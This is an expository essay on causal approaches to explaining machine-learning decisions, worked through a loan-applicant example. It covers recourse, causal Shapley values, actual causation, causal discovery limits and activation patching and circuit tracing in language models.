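where *h* is the bank's decision, *x* is the applicant as she is now, and *x* with the subscript *A* is the applicant after action *A* has had all its effects. If the causal model is right, the result never costs more than acting on a counterfactual explanation, because the search includes those actions too.

The cost function influences the advice as much as the causal model does. For this applicant, the method recommended earning 10,000 more and rated saving 5,000 more as about twice as costly. This is because Karimi and colleagues divided each change by the feature's range, and incomes in their simulated population vary much more widely than savings. Measured in dollars, saving 5,000 more would have the lower cost. Neither measure captures how hard it is for this woman to find a better-paid job.

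They also tested the method on German credit records, using linear regression to fit the causal equations to the data. One model classified a 32-year-old man seeking a $1,938 loan over 24 months as a risky customer. The advice from an ordinary counterfactual explanation was to wait six years. The advice from the causal method was to apply a year later for $800 less, with a predicted drop in the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, the ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These reductions in effort depend on the fitted equations, which also supplied the predicted consequences. Nobody followed the advice and reapplied, so the experiment cannot show that it would have worked.

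How someone carries out an action also matters. If an aunt sets the applicant's savings at exactly 30,000 dollars, she replaces the savings equation. If she instead gives the applicant 2,500 dollars, the gift adds to whatever the applicant saves herself. With that gift and an income of 80,000, the applicant would have 0.3 × 80,000 + 2,500 + 2,500 = 29,000 in savings and reach 225,000 again. Karimi and colleagues call such an addition a soft intervention, and point out that recommending that anyone stop saving regularly would be unwise.

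A causal model also separates features that nobody can change from features that people can change only indirectly. An applicant can't change her race or directly set her credit score, but the score may rise when her income or savings do. A method that treats the features as independent has to put race and credit score in the same category.

### Shapley values that follow the consequences

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply the same idea to attribution. They keep Shapley's formula and change the definition of *v(S)*, the expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known:

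$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Adding a feature now means intervening to set its value, and the features not yet added change as the causal model predicts. Heskes and colleagues use the average prediction over the data as the baseline. The calculation below instead uses the single reference applicant from before, who earns 80,000 and has 30,000 in savings, to keep the arithmetic short. Her *u* is 30,000 − 0.3 × 80,000 = 6,000.

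| Features set to the refused applicant's values | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 30,000 | 230,000 |
| Income | 75,000 | 28,500 | 217,500 |
| Savings | 80,000 | 25,000 | 205,000 |
| Both | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |

When only income changes, savings fall to 0.3 × 75,000 + 6,000 = 28,500, because the reference applicant would save less on a lower income. When only savings change, income stays at 80,000. If income changes first, it accounts for −12,500 and savings for −17,500. If savings change first, they account for −25,000 and income for −5,000. The averages are −8,750 for income and −21,250 for savings, compared with −5,000 and −25,000 in the ordinary calculation.

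Both pairs must add up to −30,000, because every ordering starts at the reference score of 230,000 and ends at the applicant's 200,000. The intermediate scores cancel out, so the total doesn't help us choose between the pairs.

The ordinary values show how the formula responds to each entry when the other entry stays the same, which is what an auditor of the formula would want to know. The causal values also include the effect of lower income on savings. Heskes and colleagues split each causal value into a direct and an indirect part. Here income has a direct effect of −5,000 and an indirect effect, through savings, of −3,750.

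Neither pair of values shows how much the refused applicant's score would rise if she changed her circumstances. If she earned 80,000, as the reference applicant does, her savings would grow to 26,500 and her score would rise by 12,500. The causal value for income is smaller because it is an average that includes the ordering in which savings are fixed first and can't respond to income.

Frye and colleagues proposed counting only the orderings in which causes join before their effects. With interventions, this gives −12,500 for income and −17,500 for savings, and both numbers are easy to interpret. The −12,500 is the full effect of earning 5,000 less. The −17,500 is five times 3,500, the amount by which the refused applicant's savings fall short of what the reference applicant would have at the same income. The drawback is that adding a causal link of zero strength can change the result greatly.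 Heskes and colleagues describe a network that outputs 1 when two binary inputs differ. Each input normally gets one quarter of a point. If someone declares that the first input precedes the second but has no effect on it, the first gets zero and the second gets one half.

Causal Shapley values are also controversial. Heskes and colleagues report that Janzing and colleagues argue that an algorithm's inputs are formally distinct from the features in the world. When a clerk edits the income field in the bank's computer, the savings field does not change. On this view, intervening on the inputs gives the ordinary Shapley values, which are the right ones for explaining the algorithm.

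Heskes and colleagues reply that ordinary values ignore root causes and don't match how people assign credit. They trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. The ordinary values explained both predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. The causal values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so the explanations differed, which makes sense because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues left it to future studies to test whether the causal values serve users better.

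Suppose the bank changed its formula so that the score was five times savings and ignored income. Income's ordinary value would be zero, but its causal value would be −3,750 because lower income leads to lower savings. The causal value would mislead an auditor who asked whether the formula uses income, and the ordinary value would mislead an applicant who asked whether her income had held her back.

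The causal values also depend on what causes the link between income and savings. If having wealthy parents raised both, and income itself had no effect on savings, the records could look the same. Intervening on income would then not change savings, and the causal values would go back to −5,000 and −25,000.

### Which event was the actual cause?

Shapley values divide a difference among all the features. Someone who asks why a particular event happened may instead want to know which earlier events caused it, which philosophers call actual causation. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, by which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test can give the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Suzy's throw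 fails the test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, although she plainly broke it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a solution based on structural equations in 2001, in *Causes and Explanations*, and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it further. In his version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

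- X = x and the outcome both happened.
- There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep the values they actually had while X takes some different value, the outcome does not happen.
- No smaller part of X = x meets these conditions.

The middle condition does most of the work. In symbols, it requires that

$$\varphi\bigl(u;\,do(X=x',\,W=w)\bigr)=0$$

Here *u* stands for the outside influences, φ is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, *x′* is the different value of X, and *W* is the set of variables that keep their actual values *w*. For the bottle, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it. If we then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. No choice of fixed facts makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does.

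Beckers describes a hiring process with a similar structure. Either of two recruiters can reject a candidate. One rejects everyone who is religious, and the other rejects everyone who isn't. A religious candidate would also have been rejected if she were not religious, so under the but-for test her religion was not a cause. But the second recruiter did not reject her. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose she is not religious, nobody rejects her, so her religion was an actual cause of the rejection. A model could contain two such rules, and an auditor who only checked whether changing the religion field changed the decision would miss religion's role. Beckers therefore proposes judging fairness by whether a protected characteristic is an actual cause of the outcome along an unfair path.

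Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is right, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful. The earlier versions of the definition had some strange consequences. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, they count only A's voters as causes of the victory, but if a third candidate who gets no votes joins the ballot, they count B's voters as causes too. The 2015 version avoids this.

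The choice of variables still affects what counts as a cause. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match both strike a dry forest, and either would have been enough to burn it down. By the 2015 definition, the two together are a cause, but neither is a cause alone. If the modeller adds variables that record whether the fire started from the match, the lightning or both, each becomes a cause by itself. Halpern considers this desirable, since adding such variables shows that someone cares how the fire started. In a dispute over a refused loan, however, one of the parties may be the one choosing the variables.

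### Explanations that people can act on

Beckers uses actual causation to specify what an explanation must contain if people are to act on it. He starts with an example of how even causal advice can go wrong. Suppose the bank tells a customer that an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 (*u* in this example) are enough for a loan. Her savings are 0.3 × 50,000 + 25,000 = 40,000, so she scores 250,000 and the statement seems true. If she concludes that she has money to spare and spends 20,000 of her savings, her score drops to 150,000, and Beckers says she would be right to be upset.

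His remedy is to define a sufficient explanation as some values together with a set of variables that nobody may interfere with. If the values hold and nobody interferes with the set, the outcome follows whatever happens to everything else. For the customer, the set contains her savings. Some explanations don't need such a set. With the bank's formula, for example, savings of 45,000 guarantee a loan whatever the applicant earns.

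He treats counterfactual explanations the same way. The refused applicant would have qualified with an income of 85,000, provided her initial deposit stayed the same and her savings rose with her income. If she took the raise but kept her savings at 25,000, she would score 210,000 and the bank would refuse her again. So the letter should include the condition: "We would lend to you if you earned 85,000 and went on saving as you do now."

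Beckers's version of actual causes lies between these two kinds of explanation. A value is an actual cause, rather than some alternative value, if it belongs to a sufficient explanation that contains nothing superfluous and the alternative would not have worked at least as well in its place. He gives the example of a loan applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000. The bank would have approved her even without an income, so her income fails the but-for test. But an income of 250,000 is enough on its own for approval, and 200,000 would not be, so her income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause. This is useful to know if she wants to take a lower-paid job and spend her savings. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, her income is only part of a cause, together with her savings.

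The comparison with an alternative also rules out some bad advice, such as starting a fire to protect a building. When a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers and they put it out, the fire and working sprinklers together guarantee that the building survives. But having no fire guarantees the same thing without relying on the sprinklers, so the fire is not an actual cause of the building's survival.

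Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model, which a bank would not have. Under that assumption, he proves that his distinctions disappear when no input feature affects another. Setting income without touching savings is then the same as setting income and holding savings fixed. This helps explain why researchers who treated features as independent saw no need for these distinctions.

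### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Other researchers have used parts of this theory to score each feature. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) uses two such scores. Among situations that have both the feature value and the outcome, the necessity score is the share in which the value is a cause of the outcome. The sufficiency score is the share of situations in which setting the feature to that value produces the outcome, whatever values the other features take.

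One of their examples is a model with three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 when 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ is at least 0.5. The scores below assume that all combinations of features are equally likely and that necessity means passing the but-for test.

| Feature value | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| *x*₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₃ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The output is never 1 without *x*₁, but *x*₁ is not enough by itself, because one of the other two is also required. A person deciding what to change needs to know both facts, which a single importance score would merge.

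Mothilal and colleagues used the idea to check LIME and SHAP on standard datasets about income and credit. The features the two methods ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. In two of the datasets, it was easier to change the prediction by altering features outside the top three than by altering any of the top three. That comparison somewhat favors the lower-ranked features, since there are usually many more of them. Stronger evidence comes from a hospital model with over 200 features, for which SHAP ranked demographic features highest, LIME the patient's chief complaint, and a counterfactual method the information collected at triage.

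Chen and colleagues combine necessity and sufficiency into one probability and show why it can help to look beyond the single input being explained. Their example is a model that outputs 1 only if *x*₁ − *x*₂ is greater than 1, and ignores *x*₃. When all three features equal 1 and the reference is all zeros, replacing any combination of features with their reference values leaves the output unchanged. An attribution method may therefore give *x*₁ a score of zero, the same as the ignored *x*₃. Chen and colleagues also test inputs near the original, where changing *x*₁ can alter the output but changing *x*₃ cannot.

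All these scores concern causes inside the model. Mothilal and colleagues take the trained model as their causal model and assume that any feature can change without affecting the others, leaving the links between features to future work. The refused applicant would learn from a high necessity score for income that the income field matters to the bank, but not that a raise of 10,000 is enough.

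## Can the causal knowledge be obtained?

Before a bank can promise the refused applicant a loan if she earns 10,000 dollars more, it has to know how her savings would respond. The example so far has assumed the equation savings = 0.3 × income + *u*. A real bank would have to work out the equation from its records of incomes and savings and whatever its staff know about households. It would even have to work out whether income affects savings or the reverse. This problem is more serious the more questions about a model need such knowledge, and Karimi argues that all questions about a model are causal.

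### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi's *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* argues that XAI methods can be compared against a correct explanation, which is whatever the true structural causal model of the system implies. XAI researchers often blame their disagreements on the lack of such a standard. Karimi sorts the questions people ask into three pairs and matches each pair with a kind of query that a causal model can answer.

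| Subject | Questions | Kind of query |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate the data? | Observation |
| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Intervention |
| Decision | Why this decision for this input? Why would it differ if the input had been different? | Counterfactual |

Observational queries are about frequencies in data that nobody has manipulated, such as the share of high earners who also save a lot. The other two kinds concern interventions and counterfactuals, as in the loan example.

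Karimi proves two theorems about these six questions. The first, the sufficiency theorem, is that anyone who has the true causal model can answer all six accurately and completely, provided the model has no cycles and no unmeasured common causes. Under the second, the necessity theorem, anyone whose model differs from the true one, in an equation or in the distribution of outside influences, will get at least one answer wrong.

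Much of this follows from the definitions. Karimi calls an answer "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true causal model predicts. The sufficiency theorem then means that someone who has the model can calculate what it predicts. Pearl had already established the more substantive result that a single model is enough to answer all three kinds of query, but that doesn't show that the answers make good explanations.

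The necessity theorem needs a further assumption, which is that the six questions can tell any two models apart. In symbols, for any two different models *M* and *M′* in the class under consideration, some question *Q* among the six has

$$Q(M)\neq Q(M')$$

If *M* is the true model, then *M′* gets *Q* wrong, which completes the proof. But the proof relies on the assumption, which doesn't hold for structural causal models in general. For example, we can rewrite the savings equation as savings = 0.3 × income + 2,500 + *u′*, where *u′* is *u* − 2,500. This changes the equation and the distribution of the outside influence, but every frequency, intervention and counterfactual involving income, savings and the loan stays the same. One could repair the theorem by counting models that give the same answers as one model, but then the assumption would be true by definition.

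"Necessary" also suggests more than the theorem proves. A wrong model has to fail on at least one of the six questions, but it may be right about the other five. In an appendix, Karimi argues for each question that nobody can answer it without the true model. But he also notes there that causal models with arrows pointing in different directions can have the same observational distribution, in which case the two questions about data don't distinguish them. And when he discusses how a model turns inputs into outputs, he warns of reverse causation, where the output causes the input. But the output of a bank's program can't affect the savings figure that a clerk has already typed in, even though creditworthiness might affect savings in the world.

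Karimi anticipates the objection that the theorems are tautological. He replies that they define an ideal, as the Bayes-optimal classifier does for prediction. That classifier has the lowest error rate achievable on a given problem. Researchers rarely have it, but it defines what they are trying to approximate. He accepts that he has replaced the hard problem of explanation with the hard problem of finding causal models, but thinks it better to work on that openly than to invent another method with no way to judge it.

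The analogy is a fair defence of the definition, but it gives weaker support for expecting measurable progress. Researchers can compare two classifiers by counting their errors on new cases, even if nobody has the optimal one. They can't test counterfactuals this way, because nobody can observe what the same applicant would have saved on a different income. Karimi also concedes that explanations based on correlation may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge required depends on what the person wants to do. This thesis is more modest and more plausible than the one in his title.

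### Several graphs for the same records

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, from data. It can fail with only two variables. Suppose incomes and *u* both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 20,000 and 8,000 dollars. Then these two equations describe the bank's records equally well:

$$\text{savings}=0.3\times\text{income}+u\qquad\qquad \text{income}=1.2\times\text{savings}+v$$

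Here *v* covers everything besides savings that affects income. The second equation could hold, since people with savings can afford to retrain or to wait for a better job. But the two equations lead to different advice for the applicant. If income affects savings, a raise of 10,000 brings her score to 225,000 and she gets the loan. If savings affect income, her savings stay at 25,000 after the raise, she scores 210,000, and the bank refuses her again. Saving 5,000 more would get her the loan in either case.

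A third variable can help. Suppose the records also include years of schooling. People with more schooling have more savings, but among people with the same income the association disappears. Three graphs would produce this pattern:

- schooling → income → savings
- schooling ← income ← savings
- schooling ← income → savings

Such graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class, which means they imply the same independences in the data, so more records of the same kind can't distinguish between them. The graph schooling → income ← savings is not in the class, because it implies that schooling and savings are unrelated in the population. If the bank also knows that its customers left school before earning their present incomes, it can rule out every graph with an arrow from income to schooling. That leaves only the first graph in the list, so the fact about schooling also settles the direction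 of the arrow between income and savings.

It isn't always this easy. If schooling and savings were still associated among people with the same income, every pair of variables would need an arrow between them. Six graphs would then fit, one for each possible order of the three variables.

To make this inference, the bank also has to assume that variables with no association have no causal link, rather than influences that happen to cancel out. It usually has to assume that there are no hidden common causes as well. Wealthy parents, for example, could account for the whole association between income and savings. Khademi and Honavar point out that nobody can test the assumption of no hidden common causes with observational data alone. The assumption is fairly safe in their own work because they explain a program's output, which depends only on its inputs.

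Even deciding that an association has disappeared takes a lot of data. By the standard formula, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 3,100 records to detect a remaining correlation of 0.05 four times out of five. The number of possible graphs without cycles rises from 25 for three variables to 29,281 for five. Karimi says the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of variables. That is too pessimistic when each variable has only a few direct causes, but a bank can't be sure of this in advance.

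Results on real data are discouraging. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested discovery methods on a financial panel, a dataset that follows the same units over time. The data had extreme values that remained after the usual trimming, and revenue and balance-sheet items that moved almost like random walks. For 40 of the 71 actions in the data, interventions were too rare to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Tuned discovery methods recovered less than simple pairwise correlation when possible effects were ranked separately for each action, and they did no better than correlation when possible causes were ranked separately for each target.

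Some researchers now train a single large network on many artificial causal models, so that it can propose a causal graph for a new dataset. *FoundCause* (2026) describes one designed to cope with hidden common causes. Its developers trained it only on synthetic data and tested it on real and semi-synthetic datasets with up to 46 variables. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CausalArena* that good scores on such tests are hard to interpret, since a network may do well simply because the test resembles its training data.

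Language models have a similar problem. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that they have memorised popular causal-discovery benchmarks, so their scores are poor evidence that they could work out an unfamiliar causal graph. Memorisation matters less when the bank asks a model whether schooling affects income, because the bank wants the model to recall what the literature says.

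### Advice under uncertainty

Experiments would establish the direction of causation, but they can't establish everything about an individual. Suppose that in a trial of a budgeting course, half the participants later have good repayment records, and so do half the people in the control group. The course may do nothing, or it may help half of the people and harm the other half. Every trial would give the same results in both cases. But if the course does nothing, a participant with a bad record would have had one without it too, whereas if it harms people like her, she would have had a good one.

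*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* constructs a pair of three-variable models with the same property and concludes that, if the features a person changes affect other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true structural equations. This holds for any amount or type of data. The result doesn't apply to the advice to save 5,000 more if savings don't affect income, because then there are no further effects to predict.

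Without a guarantee, the bank can still aim for a high probability of success. The same paper keeps the causal graph fixed and represents each equation by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible curves. Where the data are sparse, the curves spread out and the predictions become less certain. The method recommends an action only if

$$\mathbb{E}[h]\;\geq\;0.5+\gamma\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[h]}$$

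where *h* is the model's score after the action, 0.5 is the score needed for approval, and γ sets the safety margin.

Karimi and his co-authors tested this on a simulated population of loan applicants with seven variables. They wrote the true equations, so they could check whether each recommendation would work. When the loan model was a logistic regression, advice based on fitted straight lines worked for only 19% of applicants, and advice from the Gaussian-process method worked for all of them. The Gaussian-process advice took somewhat more effort to follow, 18.0 on their scale compared with 15.8 for advice based on the true equations. The 19% is an extreme case, since the straight-line advice worked for 80% of applicants when the loan model was a small neural network and for 94% when it was a random forest.

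They also tried a method that assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates the action's average outcome for people who resemble the applicant in everything the action leaves unchanged. With the logistic regression it succeeded for 94%, at a cost of 23.7. The higher cost makes sense because the action has to work for a group of people.

All these methods were given the correct causal graph and faced no hidden common causes. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) drops the first condition. In its opening example, a mortgage applicant's records fit two graphs equally well, one in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. If the applicant changes both savings and debt, the lender approves her under either graph, but this takes slightly more effort.

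Their strict method looks for the cheapest action that works under every graph in the equivalence class. A relaxed version lets the action fail under a chosen share of them. With three variables and six possible graphs, the strict method found an action for about 91% of simulated applicants, and nearly 99% of those actions worked under the true equations. With twenty variables in a chain, uncertainty was much more damaging:

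| Twenty variables, 1,000 applicants | Applicants offered an action | Actions that truly worked |
|---|---|---|
| Must work under all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| May fail under 4 of the 20 | 436 | 184 |

So the relaxed method gave advice to more people but helped fewer of them. All 436 of its recommendations passed a fresh check against the fitted models, but the true graph could be one of the four under which an action failed. A bank that checked its advice only against its own models would not have detected the failures.

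The simulated loan test by Li and colleagues includes the uncertainty that affects the refused applicant, which is whether income affects savings or the reverse. If applicants could change their savings directly, the strict method offered an action to 937 out of 1,000. That number fell only to 922 when Li and colleagues also left the direction of this effect open. If applicants couldn't change their savings directly, the same uncertainty cut the number from 200 to 19. One would expect this drop, because someone who can reach the threshold only by letting a raise build up her savings needs income to affect savings.

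Li and colleagues still assume that the equivalence class is correct and that there are no hidden common causes. They can count true successes only in simulations, where they know the right answer. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) assumes even more, taking the structural causal model as given and leaving uncertainty about the graph to future research.

### True to the model or true to the data?

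Someone who only wants to know what the bank's program does can avoid all of this trouble. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this argument while discussing how SHAP should fill in absent features. Because it distinguishes an applicant's real savings from the number in the savings field, the only causal knowledge needed to explain the program is that the numbers in the fields cause the output.

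It follows that to explain the program, one should set the known inputs to the applicant's values and draw the others from the population, without adjusting them to fit the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here *S* is the set of known features and *S̄* is the rest. The rival version, which Lundberg and Lee had proposed in theory, averages only over people who share the known values. Janzing and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using a program that reads one yes-or-no field and ignores a second field that always matches the first. The output equals the first field, which is 1 for half the population. For an applicant with a 1 in both fields, the output is half a point above the average, and this half point has to be divided between the two fields.

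| Absent features drawn from | First field | Second field, never used |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 0.5 | 0 |
| People who share the known values | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The unused field gets half the credit because knowing it is enough to predict the output, but that credit is plainly wrong as an explanation of the program.

Drawing from the whole population can produce people who couldn't exist, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of employment. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas and colleagues favoured the rival version for risk management because testing a model on such inputs can give strongly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

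Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think that each version is right for some purposes. They use the potentially confusing term "interventional" for the Shapley values that Janzing and colleagues defend, which involve interventions on the program's inputs. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues involve interventions in the world, and so need a causal model of it.

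To illustrate a case where explanations should be true to the model, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on real loans from a lending website. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and changed as many as ten of them, one after another, to the population average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. They take this to show that the ranking is more useful to applicants, but their test changes each input while holding the others fixed, which is what interventional values measure. One of the features was age, which applicants can't change. The experiment shows which ranking better describes the model, but it doesn't show which applicants would get a loan.

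Their example of a case where explanations should be true to the data uses gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, and fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the others. Rankings based on the rival version, which they call observational, recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist choosing genes for further tests wants the dropped genes included, since one of them may be the gene that matters. But the method only shares credit among correlated genes and doesn't identify which of them has an effect. They got similar results with interventional values by fitting a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, whereas part of the calculation for the observational values took six hours.

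Observational values can also help an auditor. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a mortality model, and it still received credit because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. An auditor could use this effect to check whether a bank's formula relies on stand-ins for a characteristic the bank deliberately removed.

Neither kind of value needs a causal graph of the world. Karimi could answer that "the inputs cause the output" is itself a causal model, and he describes research on the inner workings of networks as successful causal discovery. That is fair, but it shows that his title combines two separate claims. Explaining a program may always be a causal task without raising the difficulties of causal discovery, because anyone with access can intervene on the program as often as they like. Those difficulties return when someone asks what to do about the decision.

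### Must an explanation be causal at all?

Karimi himself raises the objection that people don't think in causal graphs. They explain physical events with intuitive theories about objects, forces and friction, and they wonder what would have happened without a certain object, or what a reasonable person would have done. Such questions are hard to express in a structural causal model, whose variables usually stand for particular events or states that the modeller has listed beforehand. He tentatively proposes building models in layers, with the upper layers closer to human concepts, and admits that this is still an open area of research. He also says that a perfect causal model of the pixels in a picture would help no one until someone translated it into such concepts.

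This is a good objection to giving people a causal graph. It is a weaker objection to the view that explanations should state causes, because intuitive theories of force and friction are also about causes.

A deeper objection is that some good explanations don't state causes. Khademi and Honavar hold that satisfactory explanations are "fundamentally causal in nature", and many philosophers have agreed. In a standard counterexample, a mother can't divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by 3. No account of her movements explains her failure as well. Explanations of models can also rest on arithmetic. For example, the applicant's two attributions add up to −30,000 in any order because the intermediate scores cancel out.

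Fairness is a more consequential example. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay at different rates, and a regulator asks why the bank's risk scores don't meet two requirements. The first is that a given score means the same risk in both groups. The second is that the bank wrongly refuses the same share of good borrowers in each group, and wrongly accepts the same share of bad ones. No scoring system can meet both requirements unless it predicts perfectly. A regulator who doesn't know this might spend months looking for a fault in the training data.

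Even these explanations show what would have been different, as a defender of causal explanation can point out. With 24 strawberries, the mother would have succeeded. But the link between the number of strawberries and her failure is mathematical, so this defence gives up the claim that every explanation is causal. Karimi's theorems are unaffected, since they cover only the six questions he chose. The regulator's question can be answered completely without a causal graph, although she would need one to find out why the two groups repay at different rates.

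## Does looking inside the network supply the causal explanation?

An engineer can intervene inside a neural network as freely as on its inputs. She can read every value the network computes between input and output, overwrite any of them, and let the rest of the computation continue from there. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare this to having unlimited power to record and control the activity of a brain. With artificial networks, they write, the only limit on what researchers can observe and change is how much computation their tools require.

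The network's design also shows which values feed into which, so nobody has to infer the causal links from data. But Karimi points out that no one can follow billions of internal values. Even a true statement such as "unit 212 in one layer raises unit 4,017 in the next" tells a person almost nothing. Researchers need a much shorter causal description that is still true of the network.

### Swapping one internal value

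The basic experiment is activation patching. It uses two inputs, a base and a source, which usually differ in one respect. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give the example "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent language model completes with "Juana". If Juana is the one giving, the answer should be "Kristi". To find where a model keeps the information about who is giving, a researcher can take these steps:

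1. Run the model on the source text, in which Juana gives, and save all the internal values, called activations.
2. Run it on the base text, in which Kristi gives, and record how strongly it prefers "Juana" to "Kristi".
3. Run the base text again, but at one chosen layer and word, replace the activations with the saved ones. Everything the model computes from there on uses the replacement.
4. Compare the new preference with the one from step 2.
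5. Repeat for other layers and words.

If a swap changes the answer to "Kristi", the activations at that place carry information that the answer depends on. Using saved values rather than zeros ensures that the model has produced each value on a real input, though it may never have produced this mixture of base and source values.

### Testing a hypothesis about the algorithm

Patching shows where information is, but not what the network does with it. To test a hypothesis about that, researchers use a theory that Atticus Geiger and others set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. In symbols,

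$$\tau\bigl(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\bigr)=\mathrm{Run}\bigl(H_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps *i* to an intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's state to values of the algorithm's variables. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation alone doesn't specify where the network represents each variable, so a hypothesis also has to specify the part that stores it.

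Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that one part of it stores the sum of the first two. The hypothesized algorithm computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then outputs *S* + *c*. For the base input (1, 2, 3), *S* is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), *S* is 9 and the output is 15. An interchange intervention, which is activation patching used to test an algorithm, runs the base input with *S* set to its source value, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12 when the researcher makes the same swap in the part that supposedly stores *S*.

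An output of 12 would be encouraging, but this pair of inputs is a poor test. Each source number is three more than the base number in the same position, so a part that stored the sum of any two input numbers would also give 12. With a source of (4, 6, 8), the output would differ depending on which two numbers the part summed.

| What the part stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 8) |
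|---|---|---|
| First + second | 12 | 13 |
| First + third | 12 | 14 |
| Second + third | 12 | 15 |
| First only | 9 | 9 |
| All three added together | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% accuracy and only an approximate one below that.

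If the output stayed at 6, the hypothesis about that part would be wrong, but the network might still compute the sum. It could store the sum elsewhere, keep a second copy, or spread it over several units that also store other things. For example, suppose one neuron holds *S* + *c*, which the network outputs, and another holds *S* − *c*. The neurons hold 6 and 0 on the base input, and 15 and 3 on the first source. Swapping the first neuron alone changes the output to 15, and swapping the second alone leaves it at 6. The average of the two neurons is *S*, so we can change *S* alone by changing the average from 3 to 9 and keeping their difference fixed. The neurons then hold 12 and 6, and the output is 12.

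Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations. It learns a rotation of the activations, meaning a new set of axes, so that swapping values along the chosen axes has the effect the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe applying it to a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesis was that the network first compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two answers. No group of neurons corresponded to those two answers, but a rotation revealed them.

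### Tracing circuits in a large language model

Researchers often have no algorithm in mind when they study a large language model, but they can look for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a particular computation, and interpret it afterwards. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with a replacement model. A language model has attention layers, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information at each word. The replacement model keeps the attention layers but swaps the perceptrons for transcoders, which imitate them and are easier to interpret. Many of a transcoder's units respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. For each prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph that shows which units influenced which others and, through them, the next word.

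Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the graph showed units for Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California in Claude itself, it answered Sacramento. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights their finding that Claude used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

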